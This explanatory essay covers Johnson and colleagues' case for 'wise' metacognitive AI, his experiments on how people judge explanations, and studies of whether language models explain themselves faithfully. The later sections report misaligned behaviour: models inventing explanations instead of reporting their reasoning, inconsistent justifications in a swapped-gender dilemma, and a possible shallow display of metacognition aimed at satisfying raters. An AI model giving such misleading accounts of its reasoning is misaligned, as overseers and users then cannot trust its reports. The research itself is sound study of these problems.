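# Samuel G. B. Johnson on wise AI, explainability and cooperation with humans

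## The claim that wiser AI would explain itself and cooperate better

Samuel G. B. Johnson is a psychologist who studies how people make sense of events and make decisions when the outcome is uncertain. He earned his doctorate at Yale, where he worked with Frank Keil, and now directs a decision-making laboratory at the University of Waterloo in Canada. In his earlier experiments, he studied which explanations people accept. More recently he has turned to AI and the idea that machines need something like human wisdom before people can understand them and work well with them.

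In *Imagining and building wise machines* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026), Johnson, Amir-Hossein Karimi and nine colleagues argue that AI has become smart without becoming wise. They say an AI that could monitor and regulate its own reasoning would be easier for users to understand and better at pursuing goals it shares with them. Igor Grossmann, a Waterloo psychologist who studies wisdom in people, led the work with Johnson. The other authors include the machine-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Bernhard Schölkopf, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the behavioural scientist Nick Chater. The paper is an opinion article that reports no experiment and bases its argument on other people's findings, many of them about humans. All eleven authors share its claims, and none is attributed to Johnson alone.

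When Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) posted the first preprint in November 2024, they traced AI's main weaknesses to "one overarching failure", a lack of wisdom, and described machine metacognition (the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking) as underdeveloped in general. By 2026 they had narrowed the diagnosis to the kind of metacognition that coordinates different perspectives on a situation.

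### What the authors mean by wisdom

Johnson and his co-authors define wisdom by its function, as a suite of abilities for solving intractable problems, meaning problems that do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimization. A problem may be intractable because of its goals, as when two values cannot be compared on one scale or the decision will itself change what the person wants. It may be intractable because of its probabilities, as when nobody can list the possible outcomes, tiny initial differences grow into large ones, the underlying process keeps changing, or the situation is far outside past experience. Or a best answer may exist but take more computation than anyone has. Johnson and his co-authors use "intractable" much more broadly than computer scientists, who usually reserve it for this last case.

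People attack such problems with object-level strategies, which produce candidate answers. These include rules of thumb, narratives, in which a person builds a causal story of the situation and runs it forward, and formal procedures such as a risk score. Johnson and his coauthors see a problem in having so many strategies that conflict, as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do, though both are good advice. People use metacognitive strategies to manage the object-level ones.

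The paper's main example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms puzzle her. A junior colleague knows the patient's history better than she does. Two sound rules now conflict: trust your own judgment, and trust people who know more. Daphne first recognises that she does not understand the symptoms, so her usual strategies do not fit (intellectual humility). She asks the colleague (perspective seeking). She considers whether something unusual about this patient makes the colleague's expertise less relevant (context adaptability). Then she adopts his view (epistemic deference). These steps are metacognitive because each one manages the procedures that lead to a diagnosis.

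The last two of the paper's six strategies are scenario flexibility and viewpoint balancing. Scenario flexibility means considering the different ways a situation could unfold, as when Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost and asks what went wrong. Viewpoint balancing means recognising and integrating conflicting interests, as Willa must when she urges her children, who are fighting over money, to compromise for the sake of their relationship.

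Three processes control the six strategies. Every object-level strategy needs inputs, so the reasoner must seek them. Ron, for example, checks whether he has the relevant facts and fills any gaps. When strategies conflict, the reasoner must resolve the conflict, as Daphne does when she decides whom to trust. A strategy can also fail when conditions change, so the reasoner must monitor outcomes for nonsense. Willa would question her usual advice if she found one child taking advantage of the other.

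Johnson and his coauthors call this cluster perspectival metacognition, and they separate it from the more familiar habit of checking one's work. Someone who rechecks a sum, or asks herself whether she really remembers a name, is aiming at a right answer. Daphne could recheck a dosage that way, but she has no such test for how much weight a colleague's impression deserves, and Willa has no right answer to check against when she weighs money against affection. The distinction matters because researchers have measured checking in machines far more often than perspectival metacognition.

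Daphne's case is easier than the definition suggests. Chris Leong objected in *Summary* (2024), a critical digest of the preprint on the forum LessWrong, that putting aside one's ego to consult a junior doctor hardly counts as solving an intractable problem. Grossmann replied that the group had debated the term for a while, since different disciplines favoured different jargon, and that the examples were mainly meant to show the benefits of metacognition. That is a large concession, because if metacognition helps with ordinary problems too, the argument hardly needs the term "intractable" and the promised benefits rest on metacognition alone.

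### Four benefits and how they connect

Johnson and his coauthors argue for wise AI by analogy with humans, who face versions of the same problems as machines and handle them partly through metacognition. They conclude that better metacognition should help machines too, and they claim it would bring four benefits.

Robustness is the ability to work in unfamiliar conditions. A self-monitoring system would reject strategies that give wildly different answers to similar questions, look for gaps in its training data, and lower its confidence in new situations. It would also be safer, because a system with an accurate model of its own abilities could anticipate its failures.

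Johnson and his co-authors argue that wise AI would likely be more explainable, meaning that users could better understand its decisions and reasoning. They say that theorists disagree about how far people can observe their own thinking, but all agree that people need metacognition to justify their decisions. However, even if metacognition is necessary for explaining oneself, a system that has it may still explain itself badly. Johnson and his co-authors allow that its account could be a useful story reconstructed after the fact. They also argue that cooperation requires understanding the other party, communicating reliably and making credible promises. Metacognition would manage the strategies for each, for instance by finding out what the other party is capable of.

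Johnson and his co-authors expect the benefits to reinforce one another in a "virtuous cycle". An AI that explains itself communicates better, which helps cooperation. Cooperation also improves explanation, because a cooperative AI has an accurate picture of what its users believe and want, and can fit the explanation to them. Robustness gives partners confidence, and transparency lets people step in when something goes wrong. These links are plausible, but the paper asserts them in a single paragraph and cites no study of them. Nothing in the cycle ensures a good result either, since an AI with an accurate picture of its users could use it to make an explanation clearer or to make a poor one more persuasive.

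Johnson and his coauthors suspect that engineering wise social interaction will be necessary in addition to value alignment, "or perhaps instead of" it. Value alignment is the effort to make AI pursue the goals its users intend, but people disagree about values, and today's values may be wrong. They would align AI with good reasoning strategies and rely on institutions such as governments and markets to channel conflicting interests.

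Such a system would be hard to build. Johnson and his coauthors guess that humans get most of their metacognition from evolution and most of their object-level strategies from experience and teaching. If so, more experience may not be enough to give a machine metacognition. Ordinary training also scores a model's outputs, so a model can learn to copy a wise person's decisions without learning the reasoning behind them. As one remedy, Johnson and his coauthors suggest asking the model for both a strategy and an answer, and rewarding only the correct combination. They also suggest changing the architecture, for example by adding a module that audits the main model's reasoning.

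Johnson made the case more vividly for the public in *How to make wise AI systems*, the University of Waterloo release that accompanied the article. He said nobody would hand a toddler the nuclear codes, even if the toddler were the smartest person in the world, and that AI is "increasingly resembling a child genius" that still needs wisdom from its human parents. The comparison fits object-level strategies, which children learn from their elders, better than it fits metacognition, if Johnson and his coauthors are right that most metacognition does not come from upbringing.

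### What current models can do

In their 2026 article, Johnson and his co-authors credited language models with rudimentary forms of metacognition. Models could monitor and control some of their own internal activations in experiments that gave them feedback about those activations. They could sort mathematics problems by the procedure needed to solve them and, on easier problems, tell whether a step led in the right direction. Some could decide when to stop searching for an answer. But models often invented an answer when they did not know one, and struggled to understand their goals, their capabilities and the strength of their evidence. These findings come from studies dating from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones studied.

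Liu, Gani and colleagues reviewed the field in July 2026 (*Metacognition in LLMs*) and found the evidence still split. Some studies report reflective behaviour that resembles metacognition, while others conclude that models remain far from judging their own confidence effectively. The findings differ partly because researchers have no agreed definition of metacognition and use the word for anything from revising a draft answer to changing strategy when a task changes.

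*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two measures of confidence. Calibration is whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and sensitivity is whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that always stated 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would have perfect calibration but no sensitivity. To separate self-knowledge from skill at the task, psychologists use the ratio meta-d′/d′, which divides a measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones by a measure of task performance. For language models, sensitivity varies with the task and the subject. Models that put their confidence into words mostly overstate it, though that finding comes from a 2024 study.

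None of these measures assesses perspectival metacognition, and Johnson and his co-authors acknowledge that existing tests focus on confidence. The dissertation *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) addresses their complaint more directly. It claims that artificial systems cannot reliably work out which metacognitive strategy suits a context or when to apply one as conditions change. This is a judgment about the field, made alongside a theory of how metacognitive skills develop, and is weaker evidence than a direct test of current models would be.

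*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) examines intellectual humility more directly. It compares language models with human experts in assessing neurodevelopmental disorders, and both groups also filled in a questionnaire about their own intellectual humility. The models averaged 41.4 points and the experts 29.0, but higher scores did not go with more consistent decisions in either group. A link among the models would be hard to detect because their scores barely varied, but the experts' scores varied widely and showed no link either. So describing oneself as humble is poor evidence of the trait Daphne shows, which is knowing what one does not know and acting on it.

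Johnson and his co-authors propose giving models detailed social dilemmas and having raters score the reasoning as well as the choice. Leong worried that models could learn a shallow display of metacognition that satisfies the raters. The co-authors partly anticipate this, since they regard such tests as only a start and want AI to enter real settings slowly. Mitchell, one of the co-authors, went further in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She argued that we do not yet have adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and described AI as an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms. If she is right, the analogy with human wisdom needs more support than she and her co-authors gave it. They do concede that machine wisdom might differ from ours, because human metacognition largely serves to conserve scarce mental resources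 and machines have greater resources.

### Objections to wisdom as a goal

Some critics doubt that wisdom adds anything to intelligence. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) tries to rebut the view that a truly intelligent agent would already consider everyone affected and avoid irreversible losses, because these things bear on whether it reaches its goals. It argues that intelligence optimizes for a given goal, while wisdom involves questioning whether the goal is worth pursuing at all. It also acknowledges that intelligence has benchmarks, whereas the evidence for wisdom comes at best from individual cases. *Artificial Intelligence Needs Meta Intelligence* (2026), a position paper that cites Johnson's preprint, considers the related views that greater scale will suffice and that models already monitor themselves under other names. Its main response is that metacognition would improve efficiency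 by directing computing power to where a problem needs it. That is a good reason to want metacognition, but it does not show that scale would fail to produce it.

Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), two of whom are Johnson's co-authors, respond in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* to the objection that the term "metacognition" attributes a human mind to a machine. They define metacognition by its function: a system uses information about its own states and outputs to regulate what it does next. This regulation may be spread across tools, users and organisations. They argue that it need not be slow or resource-intensive, because good regulation includes stopping at the right point. This definition is easier to defend, but it has less to do with the wise individuals on whom Johnson's 2026 article based its analogy.

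The objection about values is more serious. In a comment on Leong's digest, the AI researcher Seth Herd argued that metacognition keeps an AI from doing what is wrong by its own standards, but that the AI could still have goals that are wrong by human standards. Herd was responding to the 2024 preprint, which stated that alignment "may not be a feasible or even desirable engineering goal". Leong also saw no reason to exempt wisdom from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal.

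Johnson and his co-authors reply that people with wise metacognition do care more about the common good, and that wise AI might too. They add that serving the common good is often the best policy even for the selfish, when partners meet repeatedly or reputations matter. But the human evidence may not transfer to AI, since wise people may cooperate because of their morals. The term "perspectival metacognition" comes from a model of human wisdom, and Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, describe that model's two foundations as perspectival metacognition and moral aspiration. Johnson and his co-authors discuss how to build the metacognition at length but say very little about how to build the morals.

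Johnson and his coauthors fall back on the argument that trying to make machines humble and adaptable is clearly preferable to racing ahead on capabilities alone. They also expect AI to remain a collaborative tool in the medium term rather than act autonomously, which fits poorly with their opening warning that AIs increasingly act as agents in the world.

A last group of critics would reject wisdom because they value explanation. In *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* (2024), written before the preprint appeared, Oscar Delaney defines wisdom as the ability to form good views by intuition. His example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that quickly picks out promising moves but cannot explain them. People can state an intuition easily but struggle to justify it, so Delaney would prefer AI that reasons carefully in steps a human can check. Leong shared the worry that wise decisions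 are often hard to explain. Grossmann replied that most definitions of wisdom do not centre on intuition, and that he has evidence from many countries that most cultures associate wise decisions chiefly with deliberation.

Much of this disagreement is about terminology, since what Delaney wants from careful reasoners is close to what Johnson and his co-authors want from metacognition. But some of it is substantive. Their wise reasoner still relies on rules of thumb and stories, and they granted in the preprint that people often struggle to explain such strategies. They hoped that the choice between strategies would be easier to explain than the strategies themselves. For example, Daphne may be unable to say why a heart sounds wrong to her but still be able to say why she asked a colleague.

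## What people look for in an explanation: Johnson's experiments

Before he wrote about AI, Johnson studied how people choose between competing explanations. In his doctoral dissertation, *Cognition as Sense-Making* (2017), he argued that they rely on the same few shortcuts whether they are diagnosing an illness, sorting an animal into a species or guessing at a stranger's motives. The shortcuts roughly track which explanation is more probable and take far less effort than working out the probabilities, but they lead to predictable errors. The 2026 article on wise machines does not cite these experiments, so their bearing on AI is an inference. If users judge a machine's explanations by the same shortcuts, they may accept one that is not the most likely to be true.

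### Simplicity and fit

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, use a plane crash to show when people should prefer a simple explanation. In their example, either the landing system failed, or the wings and the engine both failed. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance and they happen independently, the first explanation has a prior probability (its probability before anyone looks at the evidence) of 1/1,000, and the second has one of 1/1,000,000. Either would certainly bring the plane down, so the crash doesn't change their relative odds, and the simple explanation remains 1,000 times more likely.

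Now suppose that black smoke came out of the engine before the crash. A landing-system failure would produce both the smoke and the crash with a probability of only 1/10,000, while a failure of the wings and engine would produce them with a probability of 1. Statisticians call this quantity, the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, the likelihood. It measures how well the explanation fits the data. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods:

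1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10

The odds now favor the complex explanation by 10 to 1. Adding causes usually makes an explanation less probable at the outset, but also gives it more ways to account for the details.

People rarely have such numbers. Johnson and colleagues point out that even in medicine, nobody knows the probability of every combination of diseases and symptoms, and the calculation would be too much for a human mind anyway. (The 2026 article later called such problems intractable.) They propose that people instead count the causes in an explanation, taking fewer causes to suggest a higher prior probability and more causes to suggest a better fit. They call these opponent heuristics, because one favours simple explanations and the other favours complex ones.

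To test the idea, they recruited 80 people online and excluded nine. They mostly used stories about imaginary creatures so that nobody could draw on medical knowledge. In one story, elves sometimes develop feverish muffets and wrinkled ears. One disease can cause both symptoms, and two other diseases can cause one each. The story gave no probabilities. One group judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have the single disease or the other two together. On a scale from −5 (certainly the single disease) to +5 (certainly the two diseases), their average was −2.19. The other group judged whether an elf with the single disease or an elf with the other two was more likely to develop both symptoms, and their average was +1.41. People thought a single cause was more probable beforehand, but that two causes were more likely to produce the symptoms.

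The balance between the two shortcuts shifts with the problem. In 2007 the psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people would not accept a two-disease explanation over a one-disease explanation unless it was at least four times as probable. But her diseases always produced their symptoms, so both explanations fitted perfectly and only simplicity could separate them. Johnson and colleagues expected complexity to count for more when the diseases caused their symptoms only some of the time. Among 66 people, the preference for the simple explanation weakened as they expected, from −3.81 when diseases always caused their symptoms to −3.00 when the two single-symptom diseases did so 90% of the time, and to about −2.5 at 80% and 70%. The researchers had set the probabilities so that both explanations fitted about equally well in every version, so there was no mathematical reason for the preference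 to change.

The preference for simple explanations also varies with subject matter. In a study of 390 people, it was strongest for physical systems, such as ultraviolet waves, and weakest for social ones, such as volleyball teams. This matches a common belief that physical events have few causes and social events many. Yet people still preferred the simple explanation for social events. A separate sample had seen no difference in prior probability between the simple and complex explanations for the same social cases, and had thought the complex explanation fitted better, which should have favoured the complex one. Johnson and his co-authors acknowledged the puzzle and suggested that the exact percentages in the later study had discouraged people from using complexity as a guide to fit.

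### What happened when others tested the simplicity findings

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, offer a possible answer to this puzzle. Using disease stories from Johnson's experiments, they asked 233 people to estimate the prior probability and fit of each explanation, and to rate either how probable it was overall or how satisfying it was. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo adjusted for the first two estimates, and the simple explanation still scored about 27 points higher out of 100. People seem to favor simplicity beyond what they think it implies about prior probability and fit. This could explain why Johnson's participants still favored simple explanations for social events.

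In a second study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave another 233 people the prior probabilities and likelihoods. The extra credit for simple explanations fell to 13 points when people judged how probable an explanation was, but it was still 24 points when they judged how satisfying it was. Knowing the probabilities made people rely less on simplicity to decide what was true, but they liked simple explanations almost as much as before. A user's satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether an AI's explanation is accurate.

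In *Doing things efficiently*, Ori Friedman and colleagues offered a reason for liking simple explanations that does not depend on probability. They argued that people generally prefer efficient ways of reaching a goal, and so find a simple method appealing as an explanation of a result for much the same reason they would choose it to produce the result.

There is less support for the complexity half of Johnson's account. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo confirmed that people give simple explanations higher prior probabilities, but their participants also thought simple explanations fitted better, with an average likelihood of 81% against 66% for complex ones. Johnson had found that complex explanations were thought to fit better. In a follow-up, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both his result and their own, and traced the difference partly to wording, which affected whether people assumed that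 symptoms occur independently. That assumption can change which explanation fits better. A disease that causes two symptoms together in 90% of cases fits better than two diseases that each cause one symptom in 90% of cases, because the two diseases would produce both symptoms only 81% of the time.

So people may be reasoning sensibly about how symptoms go together, rather than applying a fixed rule that more causes fit better. Johnson has some evidence for the fixed rule from a different task. When people chose curves to describe points on a graph, they chose ones that were too complex, and believed that complex curves passed closer to the points even when they fit equally well. Assumptions about symptoms cannot explain that result. Still, the preference for simplicity has much firmer support than the preference for complexity.

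### Evidence nobody has seen

Another shortcut is to avoid explanations that predict effects nobody has checked for. Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, asked people to work out which spell had struck a wizard. One spell causes lumps and spots, and another causes lumps, spots and bumps. Daryl has lumps, but nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps. Of 30 participants, 25 chose the spell with fewer effects more often than the other. Psychologists call this preference the latent scope bias.

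Johnson uses a murder mystery to show why this is a mistake. If Professor Plum did it, the candlestick would have a dent. If Colonel Mustard did it, the candlestick would have a dent and the carpet would be muddy. The candlestick has a dent, but someone cleaned the carpet before the detectives looked. If the two men were equally likely culprits beforehand, they still are, because the dent fits both and the cleaned carpet gives no evidence either way, but most people would suspect Plum.

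In 2016, Johnson, his student Greeshma Rajeev-Kumar and his adviser Keil proposed that people guess at the missing evidence. They remember that most carpets are not muddy, infer that this one was probably clean, and count that against Mustard. This is a mistake because the general frequency of muddy carpets is irrelevant here. If the family dog tracks in mud every day, the carpet was probably muddy, but the mud would not help identify the murderer.

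If Johnson is right, the bias should reverse when the unseen effect is common. Johnson told 33 people about two equally common robot faults. Both set off one signal, which was on, and one of them also set off a second signal, which nobody had checked. He varied how many robots in general had the second signal on. When 5% did, people favoured the fault that set off only the first signal, at −1.95 on a scale from −5 to +5. When 95% did, they favoured the fault that set off both, at +2.80. A larger study of about 290 people used less extreme frequencies and showed each person only one. The difference between the lowest and highest frequencies shrank to less than a point. In another study, 158 people ranked which facts would help them most, and they put the frequency of the unseen effect first more often than any other fact, though it was no help.

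People also counted unseen evidence against an explanation more heavily when nobody could ever check it. When Johnson gave participants different reasons for a missing blood result, the bias was modest if the technician's handwriting was illegible and clearly larger if no test for the substance existed. He suggests that people can more easily imagine a result that someone might still obtain.

Guessing cannot fully explain the preference for narrower explanations, though. Khemlani and colleagues asked another group how likely the unseen symptoms were, after explaining that a detection spell revealed only some of a patient's symptoms. For symptoms that only the broader spell could cause, the average rating was 0.03 on a scale from −3 to +3, so these people did not assume that the symptoms were absent. Johnson's own participants did make such guesses. They were asked how likely it was that a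 deer from one of two equally common species had a feature found in only one of them. The right answer was 50%, but they said 36% when the feature was rare among other deer and 63% when it was common. Yet when Johnson tested familiar objects, such as clocks and coats, people slightly preferred the narrower category even when the unseen feature was common. He thinks people may also be matching explanations to the evidence they can see, or giving too much weight to the chance that a prediction will fail.

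Young children show the same preference. Johnston, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic Versus Heuristic Accounts of Explanation in Children*, built a toy with a fan and a light. One colour of coin turned on only the fan, and another turned on both the fan and the light. The experimenter covered the light, drew a coin at random from a bag with five of each colour, and put it in the toy's slot. The fan turned. Of 31 four- and five-year-olds, 24 guessed that the coin was the kind that turned on only the fan. When the bag held eight coins that turned on both and two that turned on only the fan, 11 of 32 made that guess.

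The children might have just picked the coin that matched what they could see. Johnston and colleagues reply that such matching should be stronger in younger children, which it was not, and that the children changed their answers when the odds changed. The second reply is weak, since a child who likes to match could still choose the other coin when the odds strongly favored it. Either way, the children took probability into account, using the shortcut when the odds were even but mostly following the odds when they were four to one.

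### Treating the probable as certain

Once people have settled on an explanation, they use it to predict what will happen next. Suppose a furry animal in the distance is 70% likely to be a rabbit and 30% likely to be a skunk, and 80% of rabbits hop but only 2% of skunks do. The chance that it will hop is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 57%. People tend to ignore the possibility of a skunk and answer 80%. Johnson calls this belief digitization because people reason from the belief as if it were either true or false, like a digital bit.

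Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross had found this pattern in 1994 when people sorted objects into categories. Johnson looked for it in reasoning about causes. His participants read about a lake that had lost two kinds of animal, either because of one species of snail or because of two others together. They then estimated the chance that the lake had another problem, such as a growth of bacteria. Their estimates rose when bacteria was associated with the simpler explanation but not when it was associated with the more complex one, even though they had given the complex explanation an average 34% chance of being true. Participants ignored the uncertainty they had reported when they made their predictions.

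When Johnson told people that a lake had a 65% chance of containing one species and a 35% chance of containing another, they still ignored the second. They took it into account only when he also replaced words such as "usually" and "occasionally" with 80% and 20%. The possibility of the second species then raised their estimates from 34% to 48%, which was still too small an increase. People evidently knew that the second species mattered even when they ignored it. Users may therefore plan as though an AI's diagnosis were certain, even when the AI reports how confident it is.

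The same thing happened with economic predictions. Participants read that a foreign government had a 70% chance of raising public spending and a 30% chance of cutting it, and predicted the value of the American stock market. Their predictions were the same whether or not a cut would help the market. People who reported more investing experience did no better. One objection is that participants may have been giving the single most likely value, in which case they were right to ignore the cut. Johnson answers that everyone would have had to read the question that way, and that people in similar tasks predict the less likely outcome about as often as it occurs. The objection also does not apply to an earlier study, in which people estimated the probability that the market would rise and also ignored the less likely policy.

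*Belief digitization*, by Johnson, Merchant and Keil, later reported eight studies, also concluding that people treat uncertain information as either true or false when they draw further inferences from it. This challenges the idea that people reason by probability more fundamentally than the other two shortcuts do. Someone who uses simplicity to estimate a probability may still have degrees of belief, but someone who digitizes discards them just when they would be useful. Digitizing is not inevitable, though, since other researchers have found that people are more likely to keep several categories in mind when one of them is dangerous.

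### From explanation to choice

Most of these experiments have a right answer, so Johnson could show that people missed it. But he has long argued that the shortcuts are useful when nobody knows the probabilities. Someone trying to forecast a war or understand a friend's odd decision, for example, has no correct calculation to rely on.

In 2023 Johnson, Avri Bilovich and David Tuckett proposed conviction narrative theory, an account of how people choose in such situations. They argue that people decide using narratives, which represent what caused what, in what order, and whether it was good or bad. A person adopts the narrative that seems to explain the facts best, uses it to imagine what would happen if she acted, and chooses according to how she feels about that future, without needing to calculate probabilities. An investor who blames a company's troubles on incompetent managers will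 imagine a different future from one who blames a temporary shortage, and may sell where the other would buy.

On this theory, choosing an explanation is the first step in deciding what to do, so any bias in how people choose explanations carries over into their actions. The theory also helps explain belief digitization, since people can predict what follows from one story much more easily than they can average the predictions of several.

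The 2026 article cites this theory and includes narratives among its object-level strategies. It does not mention belief digitization, but scenario flexibility looks like a remedy for it, because to imagine his candidate's defeat, Ron has to think through a story he would otherwise have ignored.

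## Whether metacognition would make AI explain itself accurately

Johnson's experiments study what makes people accept an explanation, not whether it is true. Users can rarely check the truth when an AI explains its own decision. Johnson and colleagues argue that metacognition would help. People need it to justify their decisions, and a wise AI would have more of it than current systems do, which would likely make the AI more explainable.

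Being necessary does not make metacognition sufficient, but it does support a weaker conclusion. If no system can explain itself accurately without metacognition, then finding that a system has it raises the probability that its explanations are accurate:

P(accurate, given metacognition) = P(accurate) / P(metacognition)

Suppose a tenth of all AI systems explained themselves accurately, and that half of all systems, including all the accurate ones, had metacognition. Then 20% of the systems with metacognition would explain themselves accurately, compared with 10% of all systems. The more common metacognition is, the less we learn from finding it in a system. Johnson and his co-authors grant that current models already have a rudimentary form of metacognition, so they need the stronger claim that improving it improves explanations.

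They also start from what people need to justify a decision, and a justification can be convincing without giving the actual reason. A manager who hires a friend can cite the friend's real qualifications, but a faithful explanation would have to mention the friendship if that was the deciding factor.

### Observing reasons or inferring them

Whether metacognition leads to faithful explanations depends on how it works, and the paper offers two accounts. On the classical view, people observe their own reasoning and report what they saw. Daphne, the cardiologist, notices that she does not know enough, so she asks her colleague and changes her mind because of what he tells her. She can report each step because she was aware of it at the time. An AI built this way could explain a decision by reporting the process that led to it. It would have to choose which causes to mention, but it would not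 have to guess at them.

Nick Chater, one of the co-authors, holds that the mind is "flat", with no hidden reasons for introspection to uncover. On his view, Daphne sees that she called her colleague and infers a likely reason. In the 2024 preprint, Johnson and colleagues said that such inferences are vague and often wrong, though people can draw on plenty of observations of themselves. An AI with a flat mind would need a further step to build a story about its decision. The 2026 article concedes that, if this view is right, the most anyone can hope for is more useful reconstructions after the fact.

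The preprint argued that a reconstruction is still valuable because a stated reason can guide later behaviour. If Daphne says she deferred because her colleague knew the patient's history, she has given herself a rule, and others can hold her to it next time. The authors therefore required an AI's story to explain its past behaviour coherently and to constrain its future behaviour. This is a sensible standard, but a false story can meet it. If Daphne really deferred because she was tired, and afterwards follows the rule she made up, her explanation has made her more predictable. But a hospital investigating that first decision would still have the wrong cause.

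### Whether choices of strategy are easier to explain

In the preprint, Johnson and his co-authors hoped that choices of strategy would be easier to explain. They reasoned that abstract notions are often easier to explain than concrete details, citing a 2002 paper by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. The published article leaves out this reasoning.

Rozenblit and Keil's main finding was that people overrate their own explanations. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method, in which participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings of their own understanding were lower after they tried to explain than before. They overrated themselves more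 on causal mechanisms than on facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

This gives the preprint some support. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. If so, they understand the more abstract level but wrongly think they also understand the details. Choosing a strategy may also be more like following a procedure than like the workings of a zipper. But Rozenblit and Keil asked about devices, not about participants' own decisions, so applying their result to metacognition is a guess.

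Their result is also a reason for caution, since an abstract explanation can leave people thinking they understand more than they do. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one, and expects this to happen more as answers become easier to get. An AI could truthfully say that it consulted a specialist system because the case was unusual, and the user would still not know why it settled on this diagnosis.

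### How well explanations predict behaviour

Johnson and his co-authors acknowledge that current models often make up explanations instead of reporting their reasoning, citing *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can test for this by planting a cue that sways the model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that newer models are swayed by such cues less often, so the tests have few cases to measure.

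They test prediction instead. A model says whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model sees the answer and predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction, and Mayne and colleagues express the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

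If explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain would be 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Explanations helped with every model, with gains of 11% to 36.5%. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran similar tests with human users as well as models and also got positive results.

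But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five models making predictions. In one dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

This comes close to testing the preprint's requirement that an explanation fit later behaviour, but the models answered each case separately, so they had no earlier explanation to match. The gains were smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6%, and largest for diabetes, at about 43%. The explanations therefore helped least with conflicts between values, where Johnson and his co-authors most want AI to be wise.

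Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations worked better in every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, out of gains of 30% to 36%. The other model's explanation therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. This fits Chater's view better than the classical one, although a model's true report of its own reasoning could still match an outsider's good guess. The remaining tenth suggests that models know some things about themselves that outsiders don't.

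### Whether models can observe their own states

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, looked for such knowledge by changing a model's internal activity and asking what it noticed. He recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, while it read text in capital letters. He then subtracted its activations for a control text and added the difference to its activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might inject thoughts, and it reported one related to loudness or shouting. It did so before the injection had visibly affected its writing, so it could not have inferred this from its own words. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

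In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer where it did not belong, and the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The model had evidently drawn on its earlier internal state, as the classical view requires, but Lindsey had planted the intention it reported.

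In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) think such experiments prove less than they seem to. Their criteria for introspection are that a report depends on information absent from the input and comes from a representation of the model's own states. A simple alarm that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activity passed a threshold could be accurate without drawing on such a representation.

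Singh and colleagues re-examined a 2025 experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations. Johnson and his co-authors cite the experiment in their 2026 article as evidence that models can monitor their own activity. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the team scrambled the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always picking the more common label. This undermines one of the article's main examples of machine metacognition.

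Singh and colleagues also used prompts to push four open-weight models towards a concept without changing their activations. The models often reported an injection anyway, so they seem to have noticed something unusual without knowing what it was. The researchers could not repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models because those are not available outside Anthropic.

Later work is more favourable. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed models' internal states while keeping the visible text the same, and found that this changed the models' reports. It also found signs that models process information about their states before answering, rather than translating a state directly into words. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a model uses the same computation to make a decision and to report on it. This test comes closest to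 the classical view, on which Daphne's report is an observation only if it draws on the thoughts that led to her decision. Injection experiments test something more basic, since noticing an inserted concept is very different from knowing why one chose a treatment.

### Training models to report their reasons

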